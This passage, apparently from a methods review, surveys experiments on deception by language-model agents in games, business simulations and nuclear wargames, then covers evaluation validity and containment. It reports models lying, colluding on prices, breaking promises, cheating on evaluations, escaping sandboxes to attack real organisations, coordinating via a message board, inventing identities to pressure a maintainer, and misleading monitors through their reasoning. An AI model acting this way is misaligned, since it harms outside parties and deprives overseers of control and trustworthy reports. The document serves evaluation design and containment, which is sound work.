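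Eight models each played the informed agent 49 times. Casey and colleagues classify 73% of these runs as deceptive, with rates ranging from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Claude Opus 5 proposed the death room to another agent in 90% of its runs, which is clearly deceptive. But the definition of deception is broad enough to cover what Grok 4.6 did most often, which was to stay silent or endorse someone else's plan that put another agent in the death room. Silence alone is closer to secrecy than to deception. Only one run fell into the category for false statements about a room's safety or the agent's own knowledge.

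It is harder to tell whether the deception succeeded, because the outcomes hardly depended on it. The informed agent had a food room to itself in 91% of runs, with little difference between honest and deceptive runs. At least one other agent entered the death room in 94% of runs. If four agents take a room each, one of them has to enter the death room, so the informed agent only needs to avoid it and keep quiet.

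The game's results on detection are mainly about agents that doubt the truth. Among agents that received an honest warning, 44% of those that questioned it entered the death room, compared with 21% of those that didn't. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, which lured others most often, were also the most likely to question honest warnings. As with decoys, a test of detection therefore has to count false alarms as well as lies caught.

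Two variations show how much a model's inclination to deceive depends on the situation. When all the agents learned that one of them knew which room was the death room, the share of deceptive runs fell from 90% to 0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% for Claude Opus 5, but stayed high for Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6. The number of runs with direct false statements rose from 1 to 42, and in nearly all of these the informed agent denied knowing. Telling the informed agent that the death room was permanently fatal substantially reduced deception only in Claude Opus 5, which still deceived in 76% of runs.

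This is better evidence about inclination than Among Us, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Every agent is told to maximise its score, and the informed agent is told that its knowledge is secret. Casey and colleagues acknowledge that these instructions make dishonesty rational and that models may take the consequences less seriously in a game.

### Business simulations

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, uses a simulated business instead of a game. In its Vending-Bench 2, an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year, ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers (Epoch AI, *Vending-Bench 2*). In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing machines and can e-mail one another. Their task is to make money, and nobody assigns them a role that requires lying.

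Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. In the benchmark's Arena, where models compete against each other, Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to initiate price collusion. In a later round, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded two competitors to sell drinks for no less than $2.15 and then cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch article quoted by Reece (2026). Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished that round with the highest average balance, $11,182.

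Honest play can also win. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports a claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics while Claude Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman has an interest in this result, but he cites Andon Labs as his source.

These simulations come closest to showing what a model does when deception is useful but not required. But a few runs of a year-long simulation provide examples of deception more readily than estimates of how often it happens, and the models may still treat the simulation as a game. An honest agent can also behave badly in these simulations. For example, an agent that keeps its promise to a price cartel is honest with its competitors but harms its customers.

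In one task in *Trilemma* (2026), 41 of 135 agents acting on behalf of users made false claims, and another 66 misdirected the other side without making any. Instructing agents never to lie for the user made no clear difference, as about 30 of 100 made false claims with or without the instruction. A rule against lying also doesn't forbid misdirection, which was the more common tactic.

### Private plans and public promises

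GPT-5.6 Sol's price cut shows that it broke an agreement, but not whether it intended to when it proposed the agreement. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to identify which broken promises were planned. In each round, five agents privately write down what they plan to do, publicly announce an action, and then choose their real action. A broken promise counts as premeditated if the agent's announcement differs from both its plan and its final action.

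They tested GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 in six classic games, each lasting ten rounds. With five copies of the same model playing together, the share of broken promises depended heavily on the game:

- GPT-5.2 broke 15.3% of its promises in the game where it was most honest and 96.7% in the one where it was least honest.
- Llama 4 Maverick ranged from 10.2% to 98.6%.
- Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 0% to 61.9%.

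In the games with the most broken promises, the player's private plan already included breaking the promise more than 90% of the time. The main exception was GPT-5.2 in a game where everyone loses unless one player volunteers. Only 4.5% of its broken promises there were planned in advance, so it seems to have usually changed its plan after hearing the other players.

A broken promise isn't always deception in the usual sense. In the Diner's Dilemma, five agents split a restaurant bill, and each gains by ordering an expensive meal that the others help pay for. GPT-5.2 agents usually promised to order the cheap meal and then ordered the expensive one. Llama agents broke 98.4% of their promises by announcing the expensive meal and ordering the cheap one. They earned about 3 points each and the GPT-5.2 agents earned 2, so the Llama agents' false announcements didn't harm the other players. Researchers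 who counted only broken promises would rate the two models as equally deceptive.

Llama agents tended to take the other players' announcements as true, which hurt them in groups with other models. In the Diner's Dilemma, a single Llama agent among four Claude agents averaged 0.02 points, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62.

The private plans are weaker evidence of intent than they seem. Shi and colleagues warn that a written plan may not reflect the process that produces the model's choice. The planning prompt also has separate questions about what the agent will do and what it will say, which suggests to the agent that the two can differ. The final prompt then reminds the agent of its plan, which may encourage it to follow through. A designer could test both effects by leaving out the planning stage in some games and the reminder in others.

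In a companion study, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), nine models broke public promises in about 56.6% of one-round scenarios, and most of the models did so without stating that they were breaking a promise. The researchers assigned these promises, whereas the agents in *When Agents Lie* wrote their own. The models' apparent awareness of deceiving may therefore depend on whether the experiment asks them to plan a promise.

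## Playing international crises with bluffs and cyberattacks

When the players are governments, many of their moves are threats. Deterrence means using a threat to stop an opponent from doing something it would otherwise do, and it works only if the opponent believes the threat. Cyber weapons make deterrence harder because the victim of an attack may not know who carried it out, and a government that reveals what its weapon can do may make the weapon useless.

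Suppose a government would gain 4 points by attacking a rival, and the rival threatens a retaliation that would take away 10. The government should hold back if it thinks retaliation is more than 40% likely. If the rival has only a 50% chance of identifying its attacker, the government should hold back only if it is more than 80% sure that the rival would retaliate after identifying it. If the rival reveals its weapon, the government may fix the weakness it exploits. If retaliation would then take away only 3 points, the government would still gain by attacking, even if retaliation were certain.

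Each of these problems invites deception. A rival that doesn't intend to retaliate can still deter an attack by bluffing. An attacker can hide its identity or make another state look responsible. A government can also claim to have a cyber weapon that doesn't exist, because nobody expects it to provide proof. Booth and Reddie (2026), in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, add that when a state discovers an intruder in its network, it often can't tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing an attack.

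### How Tantalus works

Sandia's online game Tantalus tests whether threats deter. In the released version, described in Sandia Lab News' *Researchers develop tantalizing method to study cyberdeterrence*, three players each lead a fictional country and try to raise its scores in mining, infrastructure and manufacturing. A player needs three victory points to win, and a game can have several winners or none. According to *Understanding Deterrence in Cyber Space*, a Nuclear Science and Security Consortium poster about the project, these points depend both on how high a player's scores are and on how they compare with the other players'.

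Players have a limited pool of resources. They can invest in their own country or attack another with conventional, cyber or nuclear weapons, which differ in how much damage they do, how predictable it is, and how likely they are to harm the attacker too. They can also spy. Each round has four phases:

1. **Planning.** Each player chooses an action. Green, for example, plans a cyberattack on Orange's infrastructure.
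2. **Threats.** Players can spend resources on threats. Orange, who hasn't seen Green's plan, threatens to retaliate if Green attacks its infrastructure.
3. **Revision.** A player whose plan matches a threat can change it.
4. **Execution.** The software carries out the final choices. If Green attacks anyway, Orange gets an advantage in its counter-attack.

The revision phase is the main innovation. If a country threatens its neighbour and the neighbour does nothing, an observer can't tell whether the threat worked or the neighbour never planned to attack. Tantalus records the plan before the threat arrives, so researchers can see a player abandon an attack.

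Two other rules make threats meaningful. Letchford and colleagues chose three players because, in a two-player game where one side's loss is the other's gain, hurting the opponent always helps. Each side would then attack whatever the other did, so a threat to retaliate would change nothing. With three players, a fight between two can leave both worse off. The software also picks at random how many rounds the game lasts, from 12 to 18. If players knew which round was the last, they could attack in it without fear of retaliation.

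The rules allow some kinds of bluff but not others. Players can make threats they don't intend to carry out, though every threat uses up resources. The advantage in counter-attacks also gives players a reason to carry out their threats, which probably makes bluffing less common. The software reveals some attackers only after several rounds, so a player can attack and hope that the victim blames the third player.

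The 2021 design excluded chat, so players couldn't make false promises or accusations in words. Every player had every capability, so nobody could pretend to have a weapon they lacked. Players also couldn't plant evidence against one another, although the designers considered having the software blame players for attacks they hadn't made. If the released version kept these restrictions, Tantalus tests the use of threats rather than deception in general.

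### What Tantalus found

Sandia gave different groups of players different kinds of threat and collected data from 394 games with 1,090 players. That many three-player games have 1,182 seats, so some people probably played more than once. Booth and Reddie report three results:

- Cyber threats were less effective than nuclear threats at making players change their plans.
- Players were just as likely to abandon a planned cyberattack as a planned conventional one.
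- Players made threats far less often against possible cyberattacks than against possible conventional ones.

Booth and Reddie conclude that states could deter cyberattacks but rarely try. They don't give the rates behind these results, so it is hard to judge how large the differences are, or how small a difference between cyber and conventional attacks the study could have detected. They also don't say whether specific threats worked better than vague ones, a question the team designed the game to answer.

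The results do not fully support the "working tool" conclusion, because players chose when to make threats and may have done so mainly when they expected them to work. If so, additional threats would be less effective than the ones in the data. Players may also have had good reason not to make more threats, since a threat uses resources and a cyberattack may do too little damage to be worth deterring. A designer could test how well additional threats work by having the software issue threats at random.

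The revision phase also lacks a baseline, because only players who received a relevant threat could change their plans, and some of them might have done so anyway. If the software also let some players who had received no threat revise their plans, researchers could subtract those changes from the total. The comparison between cyber and nuclear threats is less affected, because both groups had the same chance to reconsider.

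### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. Nine games had no deadline but stopped after 40 turns at most, and the other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns.

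On each turn, both models assess the situation, predict the opponent's next move, announce an intended action and then choose a real one. They choose from 30 descriptions of actions, which range from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each action has a number that is hidden from the models. A large military exercise is 40, a full-scale conventional assault 80, a nuclear test 250, a tactical nuclear strike 450 and an attack on the enemy's capital and cities 1,000. The player whose action has the higher number gains territory, and a big enough lead wins the game.

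Payne measured honesty by comparing the announcement with the action, and counted them as matching if they were within 50 points of each other.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement matched action | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Action more aggressive than announced | 18% | 10% | 24% |
| Action less aggressive than announced | 10% | 15% | 26% |
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
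| Wins against other models, deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Reached 450 or higher, share of appearances | 86% | 64% | 79% |

Payne concludes that Claude built trust when the stakes were low and exploited it when they were high. Its announcements matched 84% of its actions below 200 points, but 70% of its actions between 200 and 500 were more aggressive than it had announced. Part of this pattern probably comes from the measure, which depends on how many points separate the announcement from the action. A model that announces an exercise and launches a full-scale assault counts as honest because the two are only 40 points apart, while one that announces a nuclear test and threatens a nuclear strike, the next step up, counts as deceptive because those are 100 points apart.

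It is also unclear whether a false announcement could mislead the opponent in time. One passage of the paper describes announcements as a way to communicate within a turn, but a more detailed one says that the opponent sees them only on the next turn. If the second passage is correct, a false announcement can't mislead the opponent about the current move, only about how far to trust later announcements.

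One of Payne's main examples of deception includes a mismatch between announcement and action that was caused by a random accident in the simulation. On turn 18, GPT-5.2 announced a nuclear threat but launched only a conventional assault. On turn 19, it announced and chose a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes (725), but an accident turned this into all-out nuclear war (1,000), which is what the log shows. Such accidents can push a nuclear-level action up by one to three steps.

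The simulation also shows each model its opponent's last five announcements and actions, labels any mismatches between them, and prompts the model to rate the opponent's credibility. It therefore tests how models use a record of deception more than whether they can detect deception themselves.

### Nuclear use in 95% of games

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games (95%). King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) instead applies the figure to threats of nuclear strikes. Both figures are in Payne's paper, which also reports that both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of games.

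The figure for nuclear use is probably somewhat too high. It covers every action numbered 450 or above, but two of these, at 850 and 950, are only threats to launch a strategic attack, so a model that threatened to use a nuclear weapon could count as having used one. Payne's counts also include actions that reached their level by accident. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. It happened three times, twice by accident and once because Gemini deliberately chose it.

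No model chose any of the eight available concessions. Payne finds this "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming", but the scoring partly explains it. The player who takes the higher action gains territory, so a player who makes a concession falls behind unless the opponent concedes at least as much. A player can also win by launching an all-out nuclear attack, because the game ends in mutual destruction only if both sides launch on the same turn. In Tantalus, by contrast, a destructive fight can leave everyone without enough points to win.

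The deadlines created the problem that Tantalus's designers avoided by hiding the last round. GPT-5.2 crossed the 450 threshold in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. In one game, it reasoned that "there is no future turn to recover" and launched a tactical strike on the last turn. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not be the only cause. In one of those scenarios, players were told that the side that struck first would probably survive, and in another that "all options must be considered".

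Payne also argues that nuclear threats rarely deterred, because opponents de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions. Explicit conditional threats, nuclear or not, did about as badly, with opponents de-escalating on the next turn after 77 of 285 (27%). But opponents may also have de-escalated on some turns without a threat. If they did so 10% of the time, threats helped considerably, but if they did so 40% of the time, threats made de-escalation less likely. Unlike Tantalus, the simulation doesn't record what the opponent planned before it received the threat.

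### Where the escalation comes from

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, an article on the national security website War on the Rocks, League and Dawson (2026) describe a crisis game that went differently. AI players led two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. The players set their own aims and described their moves in their own words. They avoided war but carried out some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again found ways out of the crisis, this time without demonstrations. Finally, League and Dawson gave Red an explicit objective to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game ended in nuclear strikes.

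League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes from the objectives in the game, not from the models. They are responding partly to Panda and Reddie (2026), who argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that models escalate because their training text contains much more about coercion and the logic of nuclear war than about de-escalation.

League and Dawson admit that their evidence is thin, with only three cases and a few runs of each. Suppose each case had three runs, with no nuclear strikes in one case and strikes in all three runs of another. If the objective made no difference, a split that uneven would still occur one time in ten. They also don't know whether their results differ from Payne's because of the objective or because of the lack of a menu.

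Payne's data suggest that the menu of options is not enough to cause escalation. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a scenario about keeping allies, with the same menu as in every other game, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond saying that it was considering nuclear weapons. The model and the scenario both seem to matter, because GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive with a deadline, while Claude was aggressive with or without one.

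Payne argues that the Cold War setting didn't determine the results, because the three models behaved differently in it. But the setting could still have made all three more aggressive than they would have been in a different one.

Training is the hardest cause to isolate. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) summarises an earlier wargame in which all five models escalated. The most aggressive model was the only one trained without human feedback, which developers commonly use to teach models to follow instructions and avoid harm. This is consistent with training affecting escalation, but that model could also differ from the other four in many other ways.

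### An experiment to separate the causes

A factorial experiment would test every combination of the possible causes. The two studies cover only three of the four combinations of objective and move format:

| | Menu of moves | Moves in the player's own words |
|---|---|---|
| No explicit objective | Neither study | League and Dawson, first two cases: no war |
| Explicit objective or win condition | Payne: tactical nuclear use in 95% of games | League and Dawson, third case: nuclear strikes |

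None of these studies gave players a menu of actions without an objective. Their results also can't be properly compared, because the studies used different scenarios and scoring, and some of Payne's scenarios describe what is at stake more than what players must achieve.

A designer could run all four combinations with the same scenario and six models from different companies. Fifty games in each of the 24 conditions would make 1,200 games. Half would have an explicit objective and half would not, so every game would help to measure the effect of the objective, as well as the effects of the menu and the model.

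The design can also reveal causes that work only together. Suppose players use nuclear weapons in 90% of games with both a menu and an objective, but in 10% of games with only a menu, only an objective, or neither. Testing the effect of adding just one of them would wrongly suggest that neither matters.

The measure of escalation has to be the same in every condition. Judges could place each move on Payne's scale without knowing which model made it or whether the player had an objective. A move in the player's own words would reveal that the player had no menu, so the designer could first rewrite all the moves in the same style. The same rules should also determine the consequences of moves in every condition. Otherwise, the menu condition could produce more nuclear strikes only because its rules reward them. The designer could test the effect of the scoring separately by running some games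 in which any nuclear exchange leaves both sides worse off.

Comparing models from six companies would show whether the choice of model matters, but not why. To test the role of training text, researchers could take a model whose parameters are public and train one copy further on texts about coercion and another on the same amount of text about negotiated settlements. If the two copies then behaved differently in the same game, the text would be the likely cause. That result would show that such text can affect escalation, but not how much it contributed to the original models' behaviour.

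### AI players and human experts

Payne had no human players, so his results can't show whether people would have acted differently under the same rules. The most direct comparison he cites is a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues. In it, 107 national security experts played through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and language models simulated teams of players in the same scenario. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario. Those models are now more than two years old, so the size of the difference may have changed.

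There is also some evidence of agreement between AI and human players. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that AI players tended to use nuclear weapons first when they were about to lose a regional war, not when their country was about to collapse. Its author reached similar conclusions from tabletop exercises and other analysis. This is weaker evidence than Lamparth and colleagues' comparison unless the exercises and simulations used the same scenario and rules. AI and human players could also be most likely to use nuclear weapons in the same situations but differ greatly in how often they do so.

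Human players are also an imperfect standard. League and Dawson note that wargames give people a strong bias towards action, so experts may escalate more in a game than they would in office. A model that matches their play may therefore not behave as governments do.

Researchers could next have experts play Payne's game with the same menu, deadlines and scoring. If the experts also crossed the nuclear threshold in nearly every game, the rules would be the likely cause, but if they rarely did, the difference would lie in the players. Researchers could also have language models play Tantalus and compare how often the models and the 1,090 human players abandoned a planned attack after a threat. The models would need the same choice of threats and the same uncertainty about the last round.

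## Keeping a test of AI agents valid and contained

The results for AI players are valid only if the agents played the game as designed. An agent may instead behave unusually because it recognises a test, recall an answer it has read, or attack the scoring program. In 2026, agents also escaped their games and attacked outsiders' computers. Invalid scores and escapes share some causes, so many precautions help prevent both.

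### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. As with the Tularosa players, this knowledge may make an agent less cautious, so the decoys seem more effective than they are. An agent may also assume that anything tempting is a decoy, which makes the decoys seem less effective than they are.

Agents can find out a lot about where they are. In April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) described an experiment that placed an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) on its research platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

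In attack games, models may be more likely to behave worse than better when they know they are being tested, although a common worry is that they behave better. In September 2026, Anthropic described tests of its Claude models on simulated hacking tasks whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5. In all the harmful runs, the model seemed to believe that the situation was at least partly fake. Mythos 5 usually treated the whole environment as simulated, but in 24% of its harmful runs it accepted that the computers were real and dismissed the people as bots or actors.

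These rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke harmful behaviour. The models were also right that the situation was simulated, so the results can't show how they would act in a real one.

A model's written reasoning may not show whether it has recognised a test, and a belief it writes down may not drive its actions. In a transcript studied by Anthropic, Mythos 5 attacked real systems while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Researchers edited the evidence at certain points in the transcript and reran the model from there. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw single outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to read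 them as signs of a real system.

A designer can test decoys the same way, by rerunning the agent from just before it meets a decoy and removing the signs of a test in half of the reruns. If the agent touches the decoy in 60% of reruns with the signs and 40% without them, recognising the test explains much of the decoy's apparent success. If the two rates are about equal, the agent may still have recognised the test, but those signs probably didn't affect the result.

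### When the model has read the answers

Contamination means that the model has already seen the test material or its solutions. This can happen in training. For example, the HackIT paper gives the default connection delay of a fake machine, so a model trained on the paper could pass that check from memory. It can also happen during the test if the agent has internet access. AISI has caught models searching online for solutions.

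One sign is that the agent avoids decoys before examining them, as simulated attackers do when they have memorised a network. Another is that it performs better on published material than on new material. Suppose a model identifies 80% of published decoys and 55% of newly written ones, and wrongly flags 10% of real hosts in both tests. Its d′, the sensitivity measure introduced earlier, is about 2.1 for the published decoys and 1.4 for the new ones.

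A model might do better on published decoys than on new ones just because the new ones are harder, so the designer should also give both sets to people who haven't seen either. If people do equally well on both, the model's higher score on the published set probably comes from memory. To avoid this, the designer should write new decoys for each study and keep some unpublished for later tests. Publishing full transcripts can spoil a set just as publishing the decoys does.

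### When the agent attacks the scorer

If the scoring software contains a list of the decoys, an agent that finds it can avoid every decoy without any skill at counter-deception. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) measures how often models try this kind of shortcut. It defines cheating as an action outside the task's scope or against its rules that reaches the goal in an unintended way.

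The models had to find hidden flags in simulated systems, and nobody prompted them to cheat. A second language model read the record of each run and marked any attempt. All five models attempted to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
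| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI treats these figures as lower bounds, because the monitor may have missed some attempts. The figures also include all detected attempts, whether or not they succeeded. AISI's staff read transcripts by hand before publishing any capability result and, as far as they know, undetected cheating has not inflated any published result.

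Common ways models tried to cheat included searching the internet for solutions, attacking machines other than the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and thinks the details of training matter more.

Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is not a reliable check. Models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

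A deception game needs a more careful definition of cheating than a flag-hunting task does, because misleading an opponent is part of the game. An attacker may plant false clues for the defender, but it is cheating if it feeds false data to the scoring program. The rules should state which players the agent may deceive and which machines it may access. The designer should run the scoring program on a machine that the agent can't reach, and judge success by the final state of the target instead of the agent's report.

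### Three ways to score the same runs

Even if a designer finds every case of cheating, the result can depend on how the runs with cheating are scored. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, had this problem when measuring GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

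| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, even though both come from the same runs of the same model. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, so 270 hours is far beyond anything METR tested. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. It relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

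Runs in which a model cheated can be counted as failures, discarded or counted as successes, and each choice involves an assumption about what would have happened without the cheating. Counting them as failures assumes that the model couldn't have solved the tasks honestly, which may understate its ability. Discarding them assumes that they were otherwise like the rest, but a model may cheat mostly on tasks that it finds hard. In METR's data, discarding them left several of the informative long tasks with no results. Counting them as successes measures what the model achieves when nobody enforces the rules, which is reasonable to want to know about an attacker but doesn't measure skill at the task.

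In a decoy test, this choice can reverse the finding. Suppose a designer runs an attacker 100 times without decoys and 100 times with them, and agents that get stuck on decoys start looking for shortcuts:

| | Without decoys | With decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the target honestly | 50 | 30 |
| Reached it by cheating | 10 | 30 |
| Failed | 40 | 40 |
| Success rate if cheating is failure | 50% | 30% |
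| Success rate if those runs are discarded | 56% | 43% |
| Success rate if cheating is success | 60% | 60% |

The decoys reduce success by 20 percentage points, by 13 or not at all, depending on how cheating runs are handled. The designer should choose the main method before the first run, report the results of all three, and report how often the agent cheated in each condition. Here, the decoys increased the number of cheating runs from 10 to 30, and discarding those runs would hide that effect.

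### When the agent fails for another reason

An agent that never reaches the target may have been stopped by something other than deception, such as the model provider's safety filter. When Anthropic tested its filters on the transcripts of three hacking runs, the filters triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, while the agent was still reading the instructions. A designer who uses a public model with such a filter as the attacker may therefore record a failed attack before the agent has met a decoy.

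The agent may also run out of time or tokens. AISI reports that raising an agent's compute limit changes how capable it appears. A designer should therefore test time-wasting decoys at more than one limit.

A configuration error can make a task impossible, which affects containment as well as the score. In one of AISI's tests, a model given such a task was so persistent that it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. It did no damage, but the attempt set off a security alert.

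Before adding decoys, the designer should confirm that a person or a script can solve the task within its rules, and that the agent can sometimes do so. The designer should then record why each failed run ended, for example because of a filter, a broken tool, the time limit, a voluntary stop or a decoy. If the filter ended 40 of 100 runs both with and without decoys, the decoys could only have affected the other 60.

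### Agents that reached real systems

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards in hacking evaluations that should have been cut off from the internet. They communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, reached the internet and got into other organisations' systems. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports from METR's independent review that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. They were trying to work out how to get past the evaluation.

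Earlier warning signs began in May, when the agents first communicated unexpectedly, according to OpenAI's technical report. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and responders traced it to agents using a message board to move through the network. Staff on call decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

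There is little independent evidence about those earlier weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at July 7 to 13. Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, according to METR's report, reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

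In a game of attack and deception, the message board is a problem even if no agent escapes. Researchers usually treat runs as independent, but agents that share what they learn can produce correlated results. If the correlation between their results is only 0.05, 1,200 agents provide about as much information as 20 independent runs. An agent that works out which machines are decoys can also tell the others, so the test would no longer measure how well each agent detects decoys.

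OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during these runs. Irregular, a partner company, had built the test environments. Anthropic's prompt told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

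Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website had the same name as the fictional target, and continued after recognising that the company was real. Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model got into a real company's application but stopped once it realised that the target was real. But when Anthropic reran that model from nearby points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack.

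Anthropic first concluded that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the model had written. It now attributes the attacks to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. By September it had also found a fourth case, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. A letter from the office of US Rep. Casar had already criticised the company for taking about three months to notice the earliest case then known.

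Agents may make this kind of mistake even more easily in a deception game, because the instructions often tell them that some of what they see is fake. An agent that reaches a real company can then treat it as an unusually convincing decoy. Listing the systems that agents are allowed to attack would reduce that risk. None of Anthropic's prompts had included such a list, and when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

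In AISI's own incident, also in July, the agents had internet access because AISI had deliberately provided it, not because of a misconfigured network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that this was partly so that they could download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in all against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and invented several identities to pressure the person responsible into approving it. That person refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

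Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution, but agents also broke the rules in runs where the instructions were correct. If deception can develop in an ordinary hacking task, a designer who rewards deception has even more reason to specify that agents may deceive only other players in the game.

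Mythos 5 accounts for 9 of the 10 runs, out of its 43 runs in total, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounts for one out of 35. These rates are weak evidence about how the two models differ because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

### A checklist for the designer

After these incidents, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) set out practices for anyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking. The checklist below combines these practices with AISI's lessons and adds some precautions specific to deception games.

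1. **Synthetic targets.** Invent every company, person, website and software package in the game, then check that none of the names belongs to anything real.
2. **No route to the outside network.** The only connection should be to the model itself, with the access keys stored outside the sandbox. Test this before every evaluation, and block connections between runs as well. Anthropic also recommends having the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
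3. **Written scope.** List the permitted targets, actions and networks, and name the players whom the agent may deceive. Anthropic advises writing "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The second sentence becomes false if someone misconfigures the network, and an agent that notices may conclude that the internet it has found is part of the game.
4. **Decoys outside the scope, as alarms.** Put a fake answer file or a fake password for the scoring machine where no permitted move would lead. An agent that uses one has probably left the game. Keep these alerts separate from those of the decoys under study.
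5. **Independent logs.** Record network traffic and commands on machines that the agent can't change. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the package incident, because the model's reasoning persuaded it that the environment was simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about 50%.
6. **Transcripts read by people.** Software can sort the runs first, but a person should read every run that set off an alarm, every surprising success and a random sample of the rest. The random sample helps to show what the software misses.
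7. **A rule for stopping.** Write down in advance what ends a run, what halts the whole series, and who can restart it.

The stopping rule needs at least two levels. If an agent attempts to cheat in 10% of runs, and any attempt halts the whole series, the series has only a 12% chance of completing 20 runs. A reasonable rule would end only the current run when the agent exceeds its permitted scope inside the sandbox, and halt the whole series when an agent reaches an outside address or communicates with another run. Under that rule, the June 27 alert would have stopped OpenAI's evaluation without leaving the decision to whoever was on call. The designer also has to decide how to score the runs that the rule cuts short, which raises the same problem as METR's three estimates.

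### Isolation and realism

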